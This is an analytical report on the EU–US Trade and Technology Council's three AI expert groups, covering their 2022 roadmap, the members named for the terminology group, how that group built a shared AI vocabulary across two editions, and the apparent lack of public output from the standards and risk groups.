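# The three AI expert groups of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council

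## What were the three expert groups, and who sat in them?

The European Union and the United States set up the three AI expert groups to seek common technical ground on artificial intelligence. One group worked on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring and measuring AI risks. They belonged to the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum with no power to make binding rules, where ministers and officials from the two sides coordinated trade and technology policy from 2021 to 2024. The two sides agreed to create the groups in a joint roadmap of December 2022 and announced their launch on 31 May 2023, at a meeting in Luleå, Sweden. Only the terminology group has a public list of names.

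### The Council and its working group on standards

The TTC came out of an EU–US summit in June 2021, according to the European Commission's page for the Council's standards community. Its chairs were the US Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce, the Trade Representative and two executive vice-presidents of the Commission, the EU's executive. They first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Ten working groups did the detailed work, on subjects from export controls to clean technology. The relevant departments and agencies from both sides led each group jointly (Schneider-Petsinger, 2022).

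Working Group 1 covered technology standards. A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or describe something, usually written by a specialist body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the Pittsburgh statement (White House, 2021), ministers asked the group to find ways to coordinate on standards for emerging technologies, including AI. The interest was partly commercial, because a company may have to design and test the same product twice where standards differ. The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, 2022), issued at Paris-Saclay on 16 May 2022, lists reducing non-tariff barriers among the group's aims.

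### Why the two sides wanted common ground on AI

Both sides favoured what they called a risk-based approach, under which the makers and users of AI should take more care when a use might do more harm. They had put this in writing at Pittsburgh. They applied the principle differently at home, because the EU was writing a law and the United States was writing guidance.

The law was the EU AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 and which EU legislators were still negotiating when the groups began. The draft concentrated on "high-risk" uses, such as AI in critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services, law enforcement, border control and the courts. A high-risk system would need, among other things, a risk management system, high-quality data, proper documentation and human oversight, and it would have to pass an assessment before going on the market. The Commission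 left the European standards organisations to write standards covering much of the technical detail. Technical questions, such as how to measure a model's robustness, would therefore have legal weight in Europe.

The American counterpart was the AI Risk Management Framework, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and standards. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system from design through use, and NIST wrote it to fit under whatever laws apply. In December 2022 it was in its second draft. The White House had also published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Federal policy as a whole was also risk-based, but Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* described it as specific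 to each sector and "highly distributed across federal agencies". After the Paris-Saclay meeting, Science|Business' *EU and US edge closer together on AI* (2022) said the two domestic strategies were still "poles apart".

Officials could not close that gap in a trade forum, and they did not try. They could still work on the meaning of terms, the choice of measurements, and the list of known dangers. In the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, the experts hoped that compatible definitions would bring more legal certainty, quicker identification of new risks, and lower compliance costs. They put no figure on any of these benefits, but a firm that must satisfy a European assessor and also wants to follow NIST's guide saves effort if both use "bias" or "reliability" in roughly the same sense.

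### The Joint Roadmap

The first commitment came at the Paris-Saclay meeting, where ministers said they intended to develop a joint roadmap on evaluation and measurement tools, with contributions from civil society, academia and business, and promised a draft for their next meeting. By then the TTC had formed a dedicated AI subgroup under Working Group 1, because AI cut across several of the ten working groups.

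They kept to that timetable. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December 2022, and the TTC adopted it at its third ministerial meeting four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement including cooperation on AI*. Both sides already used the term "trustworthy AI" for AI that meets criteria such as safety, reliability, fairness, transparency and respect for the law.

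The Joint Roadmap has three strands: shared terminologies and taxonomies; international technical standards and tools for trustworthy AI and risk management; and monitoring and measuring existing and emerging AI risks. It treats these as connected. A common vocabulary would let people on both sides communicate about risk and so measure it in compatible ways, and shared metrics would then make the measurements more uniform.

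An implementation plan at the end divides the work into short-term and long-term objectives. The first short-term objective is to establish three expert groups, one for each strand, develop a work plan for each, and draw up plans for consulting stakeholders and outside experts, including through workshops. The plan contains no calendar dates and leaves open how many people should sit in a group, who should choose them, and whether the work plans should be public.

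The document lists tasks by strand rather than by group, but the groups are named after the strands, so their mandates are easy to identify.

The terminology group was to map how key EU and US documents, and international standards, use terms such as risk, risk tolerance and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the longer run it was to develop a shared understanding of those terms. The definitions were to be "interoperable", which seems to mean that people on either side can work with them even where the wording differs.

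The standards and tools group had two tasks. The first was to survey the international AI standards that mattered to either side, assess how much each side took part in writing them, and choose some for cooperation, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. The second was to decide how to select and evaluate tools for trustworthy AI, with the long-term goal of creating a public online repository of metrics and methodologies.

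The risk group was to develop a method for tracking existing AI risks from use cases and reported incidents, and a research method for testing and evaluating emerging risks. Benchmarks and forecasts of future risks were to come later. The plan also included a regularly updated tracker of risks.

### What the groups could not do

None of this was binding. On 29 November 2022, in a cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), the European Commission sent the roadmap to the member states for endorsement under the EU's procedure for "non-binding instruments". The text describes what the parties "intend", "aim" and "expect", and what many of the activities "could" do.

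The two sides had also protected their own lawmaking from the start. At Pittsburgh they declared that cooperation in the TTC was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either, and they repeated the point at Paris-Saclay. In the roadmap they acknowledged, in more detail than is usual in diplomatic texts, that they might differ over who should be responsible for assessing risk, whether anyone should be legally required to set up a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. They asked only for activities compatible with each side's legislation, and even the choice of metrics for the planned repository was not to "constrain or prejudge" what regulators did.

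The groups were not a standards body either, although one of them had "standards" in its name. DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, and NIST presented the roadmap to interested organisations at an event under Working Group 1. The Trade and Technology Dialogue's one-page report on the event, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI*, records their position: "Retaining full autonomy, TTC will not produce standards". ISO, the European standards organisations and similar bodies continued to write the standards. The experts could compare notes on those bodies' work, encourage people to take part in it, and offer the bodies material.

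The same report is the best evidence of how outsiders received the plan. It is undated, but the event must have taken place before the fourth ministerial meeting, in Luleå, because participants asked what goals were realistic for that meeting. They also asked how they could contribute, and whether human rights specialists and civil society would help assess AI risks. Some wanted room for the needs of particular sectors. Others questioned whether the roadmap was flexible enough for risks that had not yet appeared. The topics already included ChatGPT and other large generative models. The report lists these only as themes and does not record the officials' answers.

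### The launch at Luleå

The fourth ministerial meeting took place on 31 May 2023. In the joint statement, published by the White House (2023), ministers announced "the launch of three dedicated expert groups" and named their subjects in nearly the same words as the roadmap. They also decided to give generative AI special emphasis in the work. The statement does not list the groups' members.

At least some of the experts must have started well before ministers announced the "launch" of the groups. In the same passage, ministers reported that the groups had already issued a list of 65 AI terms and mapped the two sides' involvement in standardisation, which would have taken weeks or months. The exact date on which any of the groups first met does not appear to be public. It is also unclear how the single AI subgroup of May 2022 related to the three later groups, and the terminology group still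 used the word "subgroup" on the cover of its second document.

Stakeholders also spoke to the ministers in Luleå. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) summarises a panel on large AI models with six speakers from companies and non-profit organisations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended that the two sides jointly fund the development of standards and evaluations. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, wanted them to expand the roadmap's joint tracking of risks. She also asked the TTC to engage more deeply with civil society, because AI governance tended to attract a self-selecting group of people comfortable with technical matters.

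### The members

The only published list of names is in a footnote to the second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which the terminology group produced for the Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024. The footnote names six experts and five people who supported them.

| Organisation | Experts | Supporting staff |
|---|---|---|
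| NIST | Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz, Elham Tabassi | none listed |
| DG CNECT, European Commission | Irina Orssich | Robert Scholz, Freddy Trinh |
| CEPS | Andrea Renda | Camille Ford, Robert Praas |
| InTouchAI.eu | Gry Hasselbalch | Krisstina Rao |

The terminology group had three experts from each side. All the American experts came from one government agency. On the European side, only Orssich came from the Commission, while Renda and Hasselbalch came from outside organisations with EU-funded roles. All five supporting staff were also on the European side. Nobody on the list represented a company or a standards organisation. The roadmap had promised engagement with industry, academia and civil society, which the terminology group did mostly by consulting people outside the group.

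CEPS, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank on EU affairs. It also led the consortium behind the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded project that gathered stakeholders and supplied research for the TTC. The other members were the European University Institute, the Italian institute IAI, the events company Forum Europe and the consultancy Providence Group. Renda directed the Dialogue and moderated the Luleå panel on large models, and Camille Ford, who is also named in the footnote, wrote the report on that event. So the same few people helped write the definitions and organise the hearings for outsiders. The Dialogue's EU money probably also covered CEPS's part in the terminology work, but the footnote lists affiliations but not funding.

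InTouchAI.eu was a project rather than a permanent institution. In the European Commission's *From Slovenia to EXPO Dubai*, its team leader described it as the Commission's instrument of international outreach for "human-centric AI", the EU's phrase for AI that serves people and respects their rights. Aguerre and Hasselbalch, in *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, acknowledge that it ran under a Commission service contract funded by the Commission's foreign policy instruments service. The Pioneer Centre for AI's profile page *Gry Hasselbalch* lists Hasselbalch as the project's key AI ethics expert and research lead. The contract is probably the one described in GFA Consulting Group's *International alliance for a human-centric approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which ran from 2020 to 2024 and was worth €2,497,100. The purpose and dates fit, though GFA does not name the project. If so,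 one of the three European seats went to a project meant to promote the EU's approach to AI abroad.

The footnote is evidence of the membership in spring 2024, not at the launch. The first edition, of May 2023, lists only unnamed "Working Group 1 experts", and the second mentions that new experts had joined since then. It is unknown which of the six were there at the beginning, or whether anyone had left.

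Searches found no full or partial list of members for the standards and tools group or the risk group. NIST and DG CNECT probably supplied people to these groups too, since they presented all three strands of the roadmap together, but this is a guess based on how the work was organised.

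## How did the terminology group build a shared vocabulary?

The terminology group compared definitions that each side already used. For each term, it picked one of the two, merged them or wrote its own. It published 65 definitions in May 2023, then amended 24 and added 13 in April 2024. Neither edition defines "risk", the central term in the Joint Roadmap, because the experts set aside terms that legislatures were still defining.

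### Two columns and a joint definition

According to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's first edition, the experts used two tests to choose terms. The first was "Is this term essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI?", and the second was whether a definition would advance EU–US cooperation. They then sorted the candidates into "foundational" terms, which were essential to the risk-based approach and already had a definition in both the EU and the US, and "pending" terms, which had to wait.

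A table gives an EU definition, a US definition and a "final" joint definition for each foundational term, with a source for each definition. The 65 terms fall into five clusters: AI lifecycle (21), measurement (6), technical system attributes (15), governance (2) and "trustworthy" (21).

Few of the definitions come from law, although the column headings suggest official positions. The EU column relies on a self-assessment list by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and a glossary by its Joint Research Centre. The US column draws on NIST publications, engineering standards, software companies' glossaries and a glossary from the journal *Science*. For "profiling", the US column copies the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU column is blank in about a third of the rows and the US column is blank in a few, so there was nothing to reconcile for those terms.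 These gaps are at odds with the experts' own rule that a foundational term should have a definition on both sides.

Where both columns had text, the experts settled the differences case by case. For "reliability", the US column had a phrase from statistics about how close first estimates are to later ones. The experts preferred the EU text, which defines a reliable system as one that behaves as expected even on new inputs. They used the US wording for "evasion", an attack that makes small changes to an input so that a model misclassifies it. That wording came from a 2019 NIST paper by Elham Tabassi, who was later named as a member of the group. The measurement cluster draws most heavily on US sources. Five of its six definitions come unaltered from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, and have no EU counterpart.

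"Trustworthy AI" was the most important term to both sides, and for this term the experts kept everything from both. The joint definition begins with the EU's three components, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It continues with NIST's list of characteristics, such as "valid and reliable" and "privacy-enhanced". But the entry leaves unclear whether a system must satisfy both halves, and NIST's half does not include obeying the law.

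The experts called the list preliminary, and accepted that the two sides might sometimes need different definitions.

### The terms left out

An annex lists 41 pending terms, which the experts excluded "in order not to interfere" with EU or US lawmaking. Most are recognisable from the draft EU AI Act, such as "provider", "importer", "distributor", "operator", "user", "substantial modification" and "remote biometric identification system". These exclusions probably explain why the governance cluster has only two entries, "auditability" and "standard". The pending terms also include "artificial intelligence" itself, "artificial general intelligence", "foundation models", "generative artificial intelligence", "harm" and "risk".

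There were reasons for this caution. If officials from both sides had published a definition halfway through the negotiations, someone would have quoted it in the talks. The definition of AI was already disputed. Shortly before the December 2022 ministerial meeting, CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* described a US paper that proposed narrowing the draft Act's definition. Consumer advocates had a more basic objection. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) pointed out that EU product safety and chemicals law already defined "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice could interpret those terms.

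By that argument, "safety" was as delicate as "risk", yet the experts defined one and postponed the other. They were also inconsistent about "validation", which appears among both the pending and the defined terms.

In the Joint Roadmap, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council named nine key terms for the terminology group to work on.

| Term named in the Joint Roadmap | First edition, May 2023 | Second edition, April 2024 |
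|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | defined | amended |
| Bias | defined | amended |
| Robustness | defined | unchanged |
| Safety | defined | unchanged |
| Security | defined | unchanged |
| Risk | pending | no entry |
| Harm | pending | no entry |
| Risk threshold | absent from both lists | no entry |
| Interpretability | absent from both lists | no entry |

The roadmap also listed risk management, risk tolerance and risk perception, but these have no entries either, although "model risk management" and "risk control" are among the pending terms. The experts had to leave "risk" undefined, even though they had chosen terms for their value in understanding a risk-based approach.

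By April 2024 the experts had much less reason to wait. The European Parliament had adopted the text of the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the experts cited that text for other terms. A note in the second edition's reference list gives the page of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework from which "Definition 5" of risk comes, but no entry uses that definition, and the note is probably left over from another glossary. The experts reported that they had reviewed the pending terms, but did not explain why they left any particular one out.

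### Safety, model and AI system

The meaning of "safety" depended on which column was chosen. The EU column described AI safety as reducing the risk of accidents in machine learning, in words credited to a 2016 text by Amodei and colleagues. An accident in this sense is unintended and harmful behaviour, which may arise because developers specified the wrong objective, took too little care over the learning process, or made some other mistake in building the system. For example, a warehouse robot that is working properly may learn to knock over whatever is in its way because its developer rewarded it for speed alone.

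The US column contained a sentence from a 2022 ISO technical specification stating that, under defined conditions, an AI system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The joint definition repeats this sentence and includes nothing from the EU column.

The ISO wording lets an assessor write down the conditions and test for the listed dangers, and it covers a faulty sensor as well as a badly chosen objective. But it doesn't explain how the danger arises. When the experts dropped the EU text, they also lost the only passage in the first edition that traced harm to a wrongly specified objective. The phrase "under defined conditions" also narrows the definition, because some of the worst accidents may occur under conditions nobody thought to define. The entry for "reliability" partly addresses this by covering novel inputs, but a system can reliably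 pursue the wrong objective. The experts left the definition of safety as it was in 2024.

The group rewrote its definition of "model". The first edition defined a model as "a function that takes features as input and predicts labels as output", then listed the usual phases of work, from data collection to maintenance. The definition of the function came from the glossary of a software toolkit on fairness, and the phases came from the EU's self-assessment list. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "cat" for a photograph, so the definition suits a program that sorts things into classes but fits badly with a system that writes text or steers a robot. It is nearly the same as the first edition's definition of a "classifier".

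In the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defines a model as a core component of an AI system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. The model "characterizes an input-to-output transformation" meant to perform a core computational task of the system. The examples are classifying an image, predicting the next word in a sequence, and selecting a robot's next action. This definition is better because it covers language models and robots and treats classification as one case among several.

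The boundary between the model and the rest of the system is less clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, quotes this definition as an example of treating the model as the core of a system. The boundary matters in law because the AI Act gives different duties to the providers of models and of systems. The paper traces much of the confusion to successive texts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose AI definitions many governments borrow. It found several conflicting accounts of a model in the OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum, including a component, a representation of something, and a mapping from inputs to outputs.

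The terminology group used that same memorandum. Its entry combined the descriptions of a model as a component and as a mapping, and dropped the description of a model as a representation. This made the entry more coherent than its source, but a company could not use it to determine whether adding a filter to a chatbot changes the model or only the system. Sun and colleagues propose a more precise distinction for today's neural networks, in which the model is the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

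The experts adopted the OECD's updated definition of "AI system" rather than writing their own. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its input what outputs to produce. The outputs may be content, predictions, decisions or recommendations, and they can affect either a physical or a virtual environment. Under this definition, systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

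The OECD definition is broader than the one in an existing US statute, quoted in NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), which refers to "human-defined objectives" and to predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD version adds "content", which plainly covers programs that generate text and images, and "implicit", which allows for objectives that nobody wrote down. It was also politically easy to adopt, because by April 2024 it was already close to EU law and came from a body to which the United States belonged. The OECD had revised its definition with the EU's legislation in view, according to Sun and colleagues, and the final AI Act in turn moved towards the OECD's wording.

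### The call for input and the second edition

The revision began with a public call for comments, which DG CNECT and NIST held open from 27 October to 24 November 2023. The European Commission directed contributors to an online form and told them it would publish their comments. The experts received 34 contributions.

The group first removed comments unrelated to the list or to wider TTC cooperation on AI. It also removed comments on pending terms, so outsiders could not use the call to propose a definition of "risk". It then gave special attention to the remaining proposals that were backed by authoritative references, and again applied the first edition's two selection criteria.

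Contributors commented on 41 of the 65 terms. The experts decided that the comments on 14 of these did not meet their criteria. They considered changes to the other 27 and amended 24. Some amendments were small, such as a closing sentence on human rights and democratic values added to "trustworthy AI". Others changed a term's meaning. The first edition treated AI bias as harmful, while the second defines "bias" as differential treatment of groups and has a separate entry for "harmful bias".

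The second edition adds 13 terms, but the experts wrote that they had selected 9 new terms from the proposals and their own discussions. The other four are almost certainly "lifecycle of an AI system", "training data", "AI system" and "deep fake", released from the pending list. An overview at the end marks these four with an asterisk that it does not explain. Three of them had been on the pending list under almost the same names, and the fourth corresponds to the pending term "artificial intelligence".

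Other institutions also influenced the group's choice of the four released terms. The experts waited for those institutions to decide, then took "deep fake" and "training data" from the AI Act and the other two from the OECD.

The overview lists "deep learning" among the 24 amended terms, but the second edition has no entry for it, so it contains 36 new or amended definitions instead of 37. The reference list includes a 2015 review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, "Deep learning", which no entry cites. Most likely the experts drafted a new definition and somebody lost it in editing. Readers still have only the 2023 definition, which the experts had apparently decided to replace.

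Readers still need the 2023 document because the second edition contains only what is new or changed. Of the vocabulary's 78 terms, 42 are defined only in the first edition, including "safety", "robustness" and "accountability".

The lack of comments on 24 of the 65 terms does not establish that people agreed on them, although the experts considered it "evidence of an emerging consensus" across the Atlantic. Contributors may have agreed with the definitions, but they had only four weeks and an online form, and may have used them to comment on terms they cared more about. The experts did not say which 24 terms these were, but they must be among those left unamended. That larger group includes "structured data", "scalability" and "chatbot", on which the EU and the United States were unlikely to disagree. There were 34 contributions, and the experts' summary does not break them down by side,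 so readers cannot tell whether even a few people on each side read a given entry and approved of it. Asking contributors to accept or reject each definition would have been a much better test.

### Generative AI enters the vocabulary

The first edition appeared six months after the release of ChatGPT and contained little about such systems. It took its definition of "chatbot" from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and its definition of "large language model" from a 2022 book on AI assurance. The second definition divided these models into "generative" ones, which write text, and "discriminatory" ones, which classify it. The usual technical word is "discriminative", and the error was awkward because the list also defined discrimination against people.

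Ministers had asked for special emphasis on generative AI, and the second edition partly reflects that request. The experts removed the two-way division. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council now describes large language models as deep-learning models trained on extremely large collections of text. Most of these models can generate text, but some can only compress an input into a form useful for tasks such as classification.

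Four of the new entries concern the use and misuse of generative systems. A "prompt" is an input that describes the task a system should perform or the information it should respond to. "Prompt engineering" is the design of prompts to get desired outputs, described in the entry as "relevant, informative, and creative". This definition leaves out prompts written to make a model misbehave, whether to attack it or to test it.

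The experts prefer "confabulation" to the more common term "hallucination" for false or inaccurate responses from a generative system that can look plausible. They based the term on a paper arguing that "hallucination" is a misnomer. They give the example of an invented historical or biographical detail, and attribute the problem to statistical prediction and the repetition of training data or patterns. The AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not cover written text.

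The entries for prompt, prompt engineering and confabulation rely on the phrase "generative AI", but neither edition has an entry for "generative AI" or "foundation models". The experts also did not adopt the AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model", so the vocabulary does not cover these systems as a class.

### Where others have used the definitions

The clearest documented case is a March 2024 report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In its glossary, NTIA describes accountability as holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of the AI systems they develop or deploy, and calls this "closest to the definition adopted by" the TTC. NTIA made this comparison because OECD guidance separates accountability from responsibility, whereas the TTC definition makes responsibility part of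 accountability and covers a wider range of governance activities. A trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association, had also endorsed the TTC definition in its comments to NTIA.

NTIA borrowed selectively from the TTC list. It took its definition of AI from the US statute, "red-teaming" from a presidential executive order and "trustworthy AI" mainly from NIST, although the list's first edition had entries for the last two. It also noted that a NIST glossary of March 2023 had substantially similar wording on accountability. The similarity is unsurprising. The TTC entry is mostly ISO text from the US column, so NTIA could have found nearly the same definition without the TTC.

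Sun and colleagues cite the second edition in their 2026 survey of how institutions define AI models and systems, crediting the experts by name as Dunietz and others.

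## What did the standards and risk groups produce?

Neither of the other two expert groups appears to have published any work of its own. In May 2023 ministers reported one finished task, a mapping of EU and US involvement in AI standardisation, but the mapping does not seem to be public. There is also no public trace of the shared repository of metrics or the risk tracker that the two sides planned in the Joint Roadmap. Officials may have exchanged unreleased drafts, so the lack of public documents does not prove that the experts did no work.

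| Task in the Joint Roadmap | Progress ministers reported | Public document |
|---|---|---|
| Survey international AI standards and each side's part in writing them | Involvement "mapped" by May 2023 | None found |
| Choose standards for cooperation | Still a goal in May 2023 | None found |
| Set criteria for tools and build a shared repository | General progress on "tools", May 2023 | None found |
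| Support studies of existing tools | None | None found |
| Track existing and emergent risks | Catalogue promised in May 2023 | None found |
| Develop interoperable tests of AI risks | None | None found |
| Create benchmarks and forecast future risks | None | None found |

### The mapping of standards

The standards and tools group was to start by surveying international standards and each side's part in writing them, a "landscape analysis" in the roadmap's terms. Participation matters because committees of specialists draft the standards, and the people who attend have the most say over the wording. If the survey had shown that few Europeans or few Americans sat on a committee on AI bias, for example, officials could have encouraged more of them to join.

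In the roadmap, the Trade and Technology Council also wanted to find "critical gaps" in the standards under development. Where the science was too weak for a committee to write a good test, the two sides could cooperate on research first. They worried that standards that were unfit for purpose, late, or inaccessible to small companies could hold back trustworthy AI.

In the Luleå statement, published by the White House, ministers reported that the groups had mapped "the respective involvement" of the two sides in standardisation, with the goal of identifying AI standards of mutual interest. The groups had apparently finished the mapping but not yet chosen the standards. Ministers named no standard or committee and did not mention publishing the mapping. It could have been anything from a short list of committees to a detailed study of who had contributed what.

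Working Group 1 did publish a mapping in another field. Its digital identity subgroup compared NIST's digital identity guidelines with the EU regulation on electronic identification, covering definitions, levels of assurance and references to international standards. The report was open for comments in January 2024, and the two sides had released it by April. The TTC was therefore able to publish this kind of work. An account of which side was weak in which committee may have been more sensitive than a comparison of two public texts, but no official seems to have given that reason.

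Some of the AI work may also have gone into the Strategic Standardisation Information mechanism, which the two sides set up in 2022 to monitor international standards bodies and coordinate their positions there. In their joint statement from Leuven, published by the White House (2024), ministers said they would keep exchanging information through it. The mechanism covers critical and emerging technologies in general, and ministers did not link it to the AI mapping. They also said a workshop with outside stakeholders in Washington on 17 November 2023 had "identified relevant areas for transatlantic collaboration", but did not list the areas.

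Other organisations already list AI standards. A focus group of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, with more than 80 experts, wrote an overview of AI standardisation in five organisations or partnerships, including ISO's joint work with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The OECD's *Road Map on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises this overview. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub keeps a database of published and draft standards. It also passes the published ones to the OECD, according to Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. Neither description mentions a comparison of EU and US participation, which was the new part of the TTC's task.

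### The shared repository and the studies of tools

The roadmap used the OECD's broad definition of a "tool", which covers technical, procedural and educational methods for making AI trustworthy, such as software, risk management procedures and training courses. The planned online repository, open to anyone, would have collected metrics and methodologies for measuring trustworthiness, along with risk management methods and related tools. The two sides suggested that it might also cover ways to measure AI's good and bad effects on the environment.

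A metric is a quantity, such as the percentage of attacks on a model that succeed. A methodology is a procedure for obtaining and interpreting such measurements. There are so many of both that the experts were to start with criteria for evaluating tools and a process for selecting, including and revising them. They would later identify the metrics to add and keep the collection up to date.

The criteria would probably have been the most useful part. For example, one fairness metric checks whether people who share certain relevant features have the same chance of a favourable prediction whichever group they belong to. Another checks whether an individual would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. A system may pass one check and fail the other, so a repository that listed both without guidance would let a company report whichever result looked better.

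According to the Trade and Technology Dialogue, DG CNECT and NIST said at the stakeholder event on the roadmap that the shared repository would come "in the longer term". That would explain why it was not online by the Luleå meeting, but not why the criteria, which were part of the short-term work, were also missing. In Luleå, ministers promised only to continue their progress on "AI standards and tools for AI risk management" and did not mention the repository or the criteria.

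The commitment to study existing tools was even weaker. The two sides "expect to support" studies of standards and tools from industry, open-source developers, universities, civil society, governments and standards bodies, some for particular sectors and others for general use. Researchers would look for common approaches and gaps, and the results could inform new standards. But the roadmap's implementation plan does not include the studies in either its short-term or long-term work. No published study appears to be labelled as a result of this commitment.

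### Two catalogues from outside the TTC

The repository was meant to add to work at the OECD, whose public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* holds tools, metrics and accounts of how people have used them. Anyone can submit an entry, and OECD staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity. Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to update their entries, and it removes any entry that hasn't been updated for two years.

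The OECD also adds popular open-source projects automatically, using ChatGPT to fill in some of the descriptive fields before a review. It measures popularity by how often programmers have copied or starred a project, and its explanation gives the cut-off as the top 1 per cent in one place and the top 10 per cent in another. Popularity is a poor substitute for the evaluation criteria that the TTC group was supposed to write, since programmers can like a tool that measures the wrong thing. According to a disclaimer, neither the OECD nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools, so the staff checks seem to concern a tool's description rather than its quality.

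The catalogue is still growing. A toolkit listed by the OECD on 27 August 2026 links test evidence to both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act. It resembles what the joint repository might have offered, but it comes from a single developer and has no official approval.

NIST and the European Commission are both partners in the OECD catalogue, so they may have seen little reason to build a second one. But the OECD's account of the catalogue does not mention the TTC, and nothing public shows that the expert group contributed to it.

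In March 2023, two months before the Luleå meeting, NIST opened an online AI Resource Center with a tracker of AI standards around the world and a "metrics hub". NIST presented the site as part of its own work to help people apply the AI Risk Management Framework and did not mention the TTC in the announcement.

The Resource Center now includes a Metrology Center (metrology is the science of measurement). Each entry gives a short definition, the characteristics of trustworthy AI that the measurement applies to, and the stages of a system's life when it is useful. For instance, the "compliance rate" is the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, and NIST lists it under "valid and reliable" and "safe". Other entries describe procedures, such as testing whether a system misuses the software tools connected to it. Outsiders can propose a metric or method for public review, but here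 too, inclusion does not mean endorsement.

The Metrology Center is closer in content to the repository described in the roadmap than anything else now online. But NIST sorts the entries by its own framework, while the TTC repository was meant to build on the shared EU–US terminology. NIST supplied experts to the TTC, and ideas may have passed between the two projects, but NIST does not credit the TTC in its introduction to the Metrology Center.

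### The risk tracker

The risk group's main product was to be the tracker. The experts would build it from use cases and from data on incidents, impacts and harms, possibly after trying out some categories. It would help both sides identify each risk's origin and effects, and organise ways to measure, avoid or reduce it. For example, if a face recognition system led police to arrest the wrong person, an entry might record the setting, the cause of the false match, the harm to the person arrested, and a test that could have revealed the problem.

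The two sides wanted to update the tracker continually because new risks could appear when people used a system in a new way, when researchers learned more about a harm that had gone unnoticed, or when several systems interacted to create a "compound" risk that none of them posed alone. The roadmap also included "unknown but predictable risks" from new methods or settings, which are hard to list in a database.

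The terminology group had set aside both "risk" and "harm", so the risk group had no agreed definition of what it was meant to track. It would have had to decide whether to include, for example, a near miss or an offensive chatbot reply that nobody complained about. The baseline the roadmap called for, a "values-based understanding" of existing risks, would not have settled such cases.

In Luleå, ministers said they intended to develop "a catalogue of existing and emergent risks", including an understanding of the challenges of generative AI. They did not explain why they now called the tracker a catalogue. Unlike the tracker, which needed somebody to maintain it, a catalogue can be a single document that goes out of date. Neither appears to be public, and ministers did not mention either in their joint statement from Leuven.

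### Tests, benchmarks and forecasts

The roadmap also called for "interoperable" tests of AI risks, which presumably means tests whose results both sides could use. The two sides hoped these tests would inform consumers, support standards and help check compliance with rules.

The roadmap used accuracy to explain why this would be difficult. An accuracy score alone does not show whether a system is acceptable to deploy, because that depends on where the system operates and what harms and benefits might follow. The roadmap gives no figures, but suppose that a program screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. If it declares all 1,000 healthy, it is 99 per cent accurate but has missed every sick person. The same score could be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The example shows why the roadmap called for joint tests to examine other characteristics of trustworthy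 AI as well.

This argument also implies that, even with shared tests, a system acceptable in one market might not have been acceptable in the other. American and European testers could agree on how to count the missed patients and still disagree on how many were too many. Setting that limit is partly a political decision, and the two sides had reserved the right to make it separately.

The drafters listed other obstacles: the speed of progress in AI, the variety of system designs, and the complex behaviour and "emergent capabilities" of large deep-learning systems. Emergent capabilities are abilities that appear in a large system without anyone designing them, so a test written for known abilities can easily miss them.

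Once the risk group had a research method for testing emerging risks, it was to create benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. It could base these on studies of real incidents. The roadmap specified only that the forecasts should be analytical and "theoretically informed". Much of this work depended on the tracker, since a record of incidents would have given the experts material for realistic benchmarks. No method, test, benchmark or forecast from the group appears to be public.

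### Generative AI and the G7

The Luleå decision gave generative AI "special emphasis" across the whole roadmap, covering its opportunities as well as its risks. Ministers said the work would complement the Hiroshima process, a parallel AI effort by the G7 group of large advanced economies. The terminology group responded with new definitions, but the only specific product on generative AI that ministers assigned in the other groups' fields was the promised risk catalogue.

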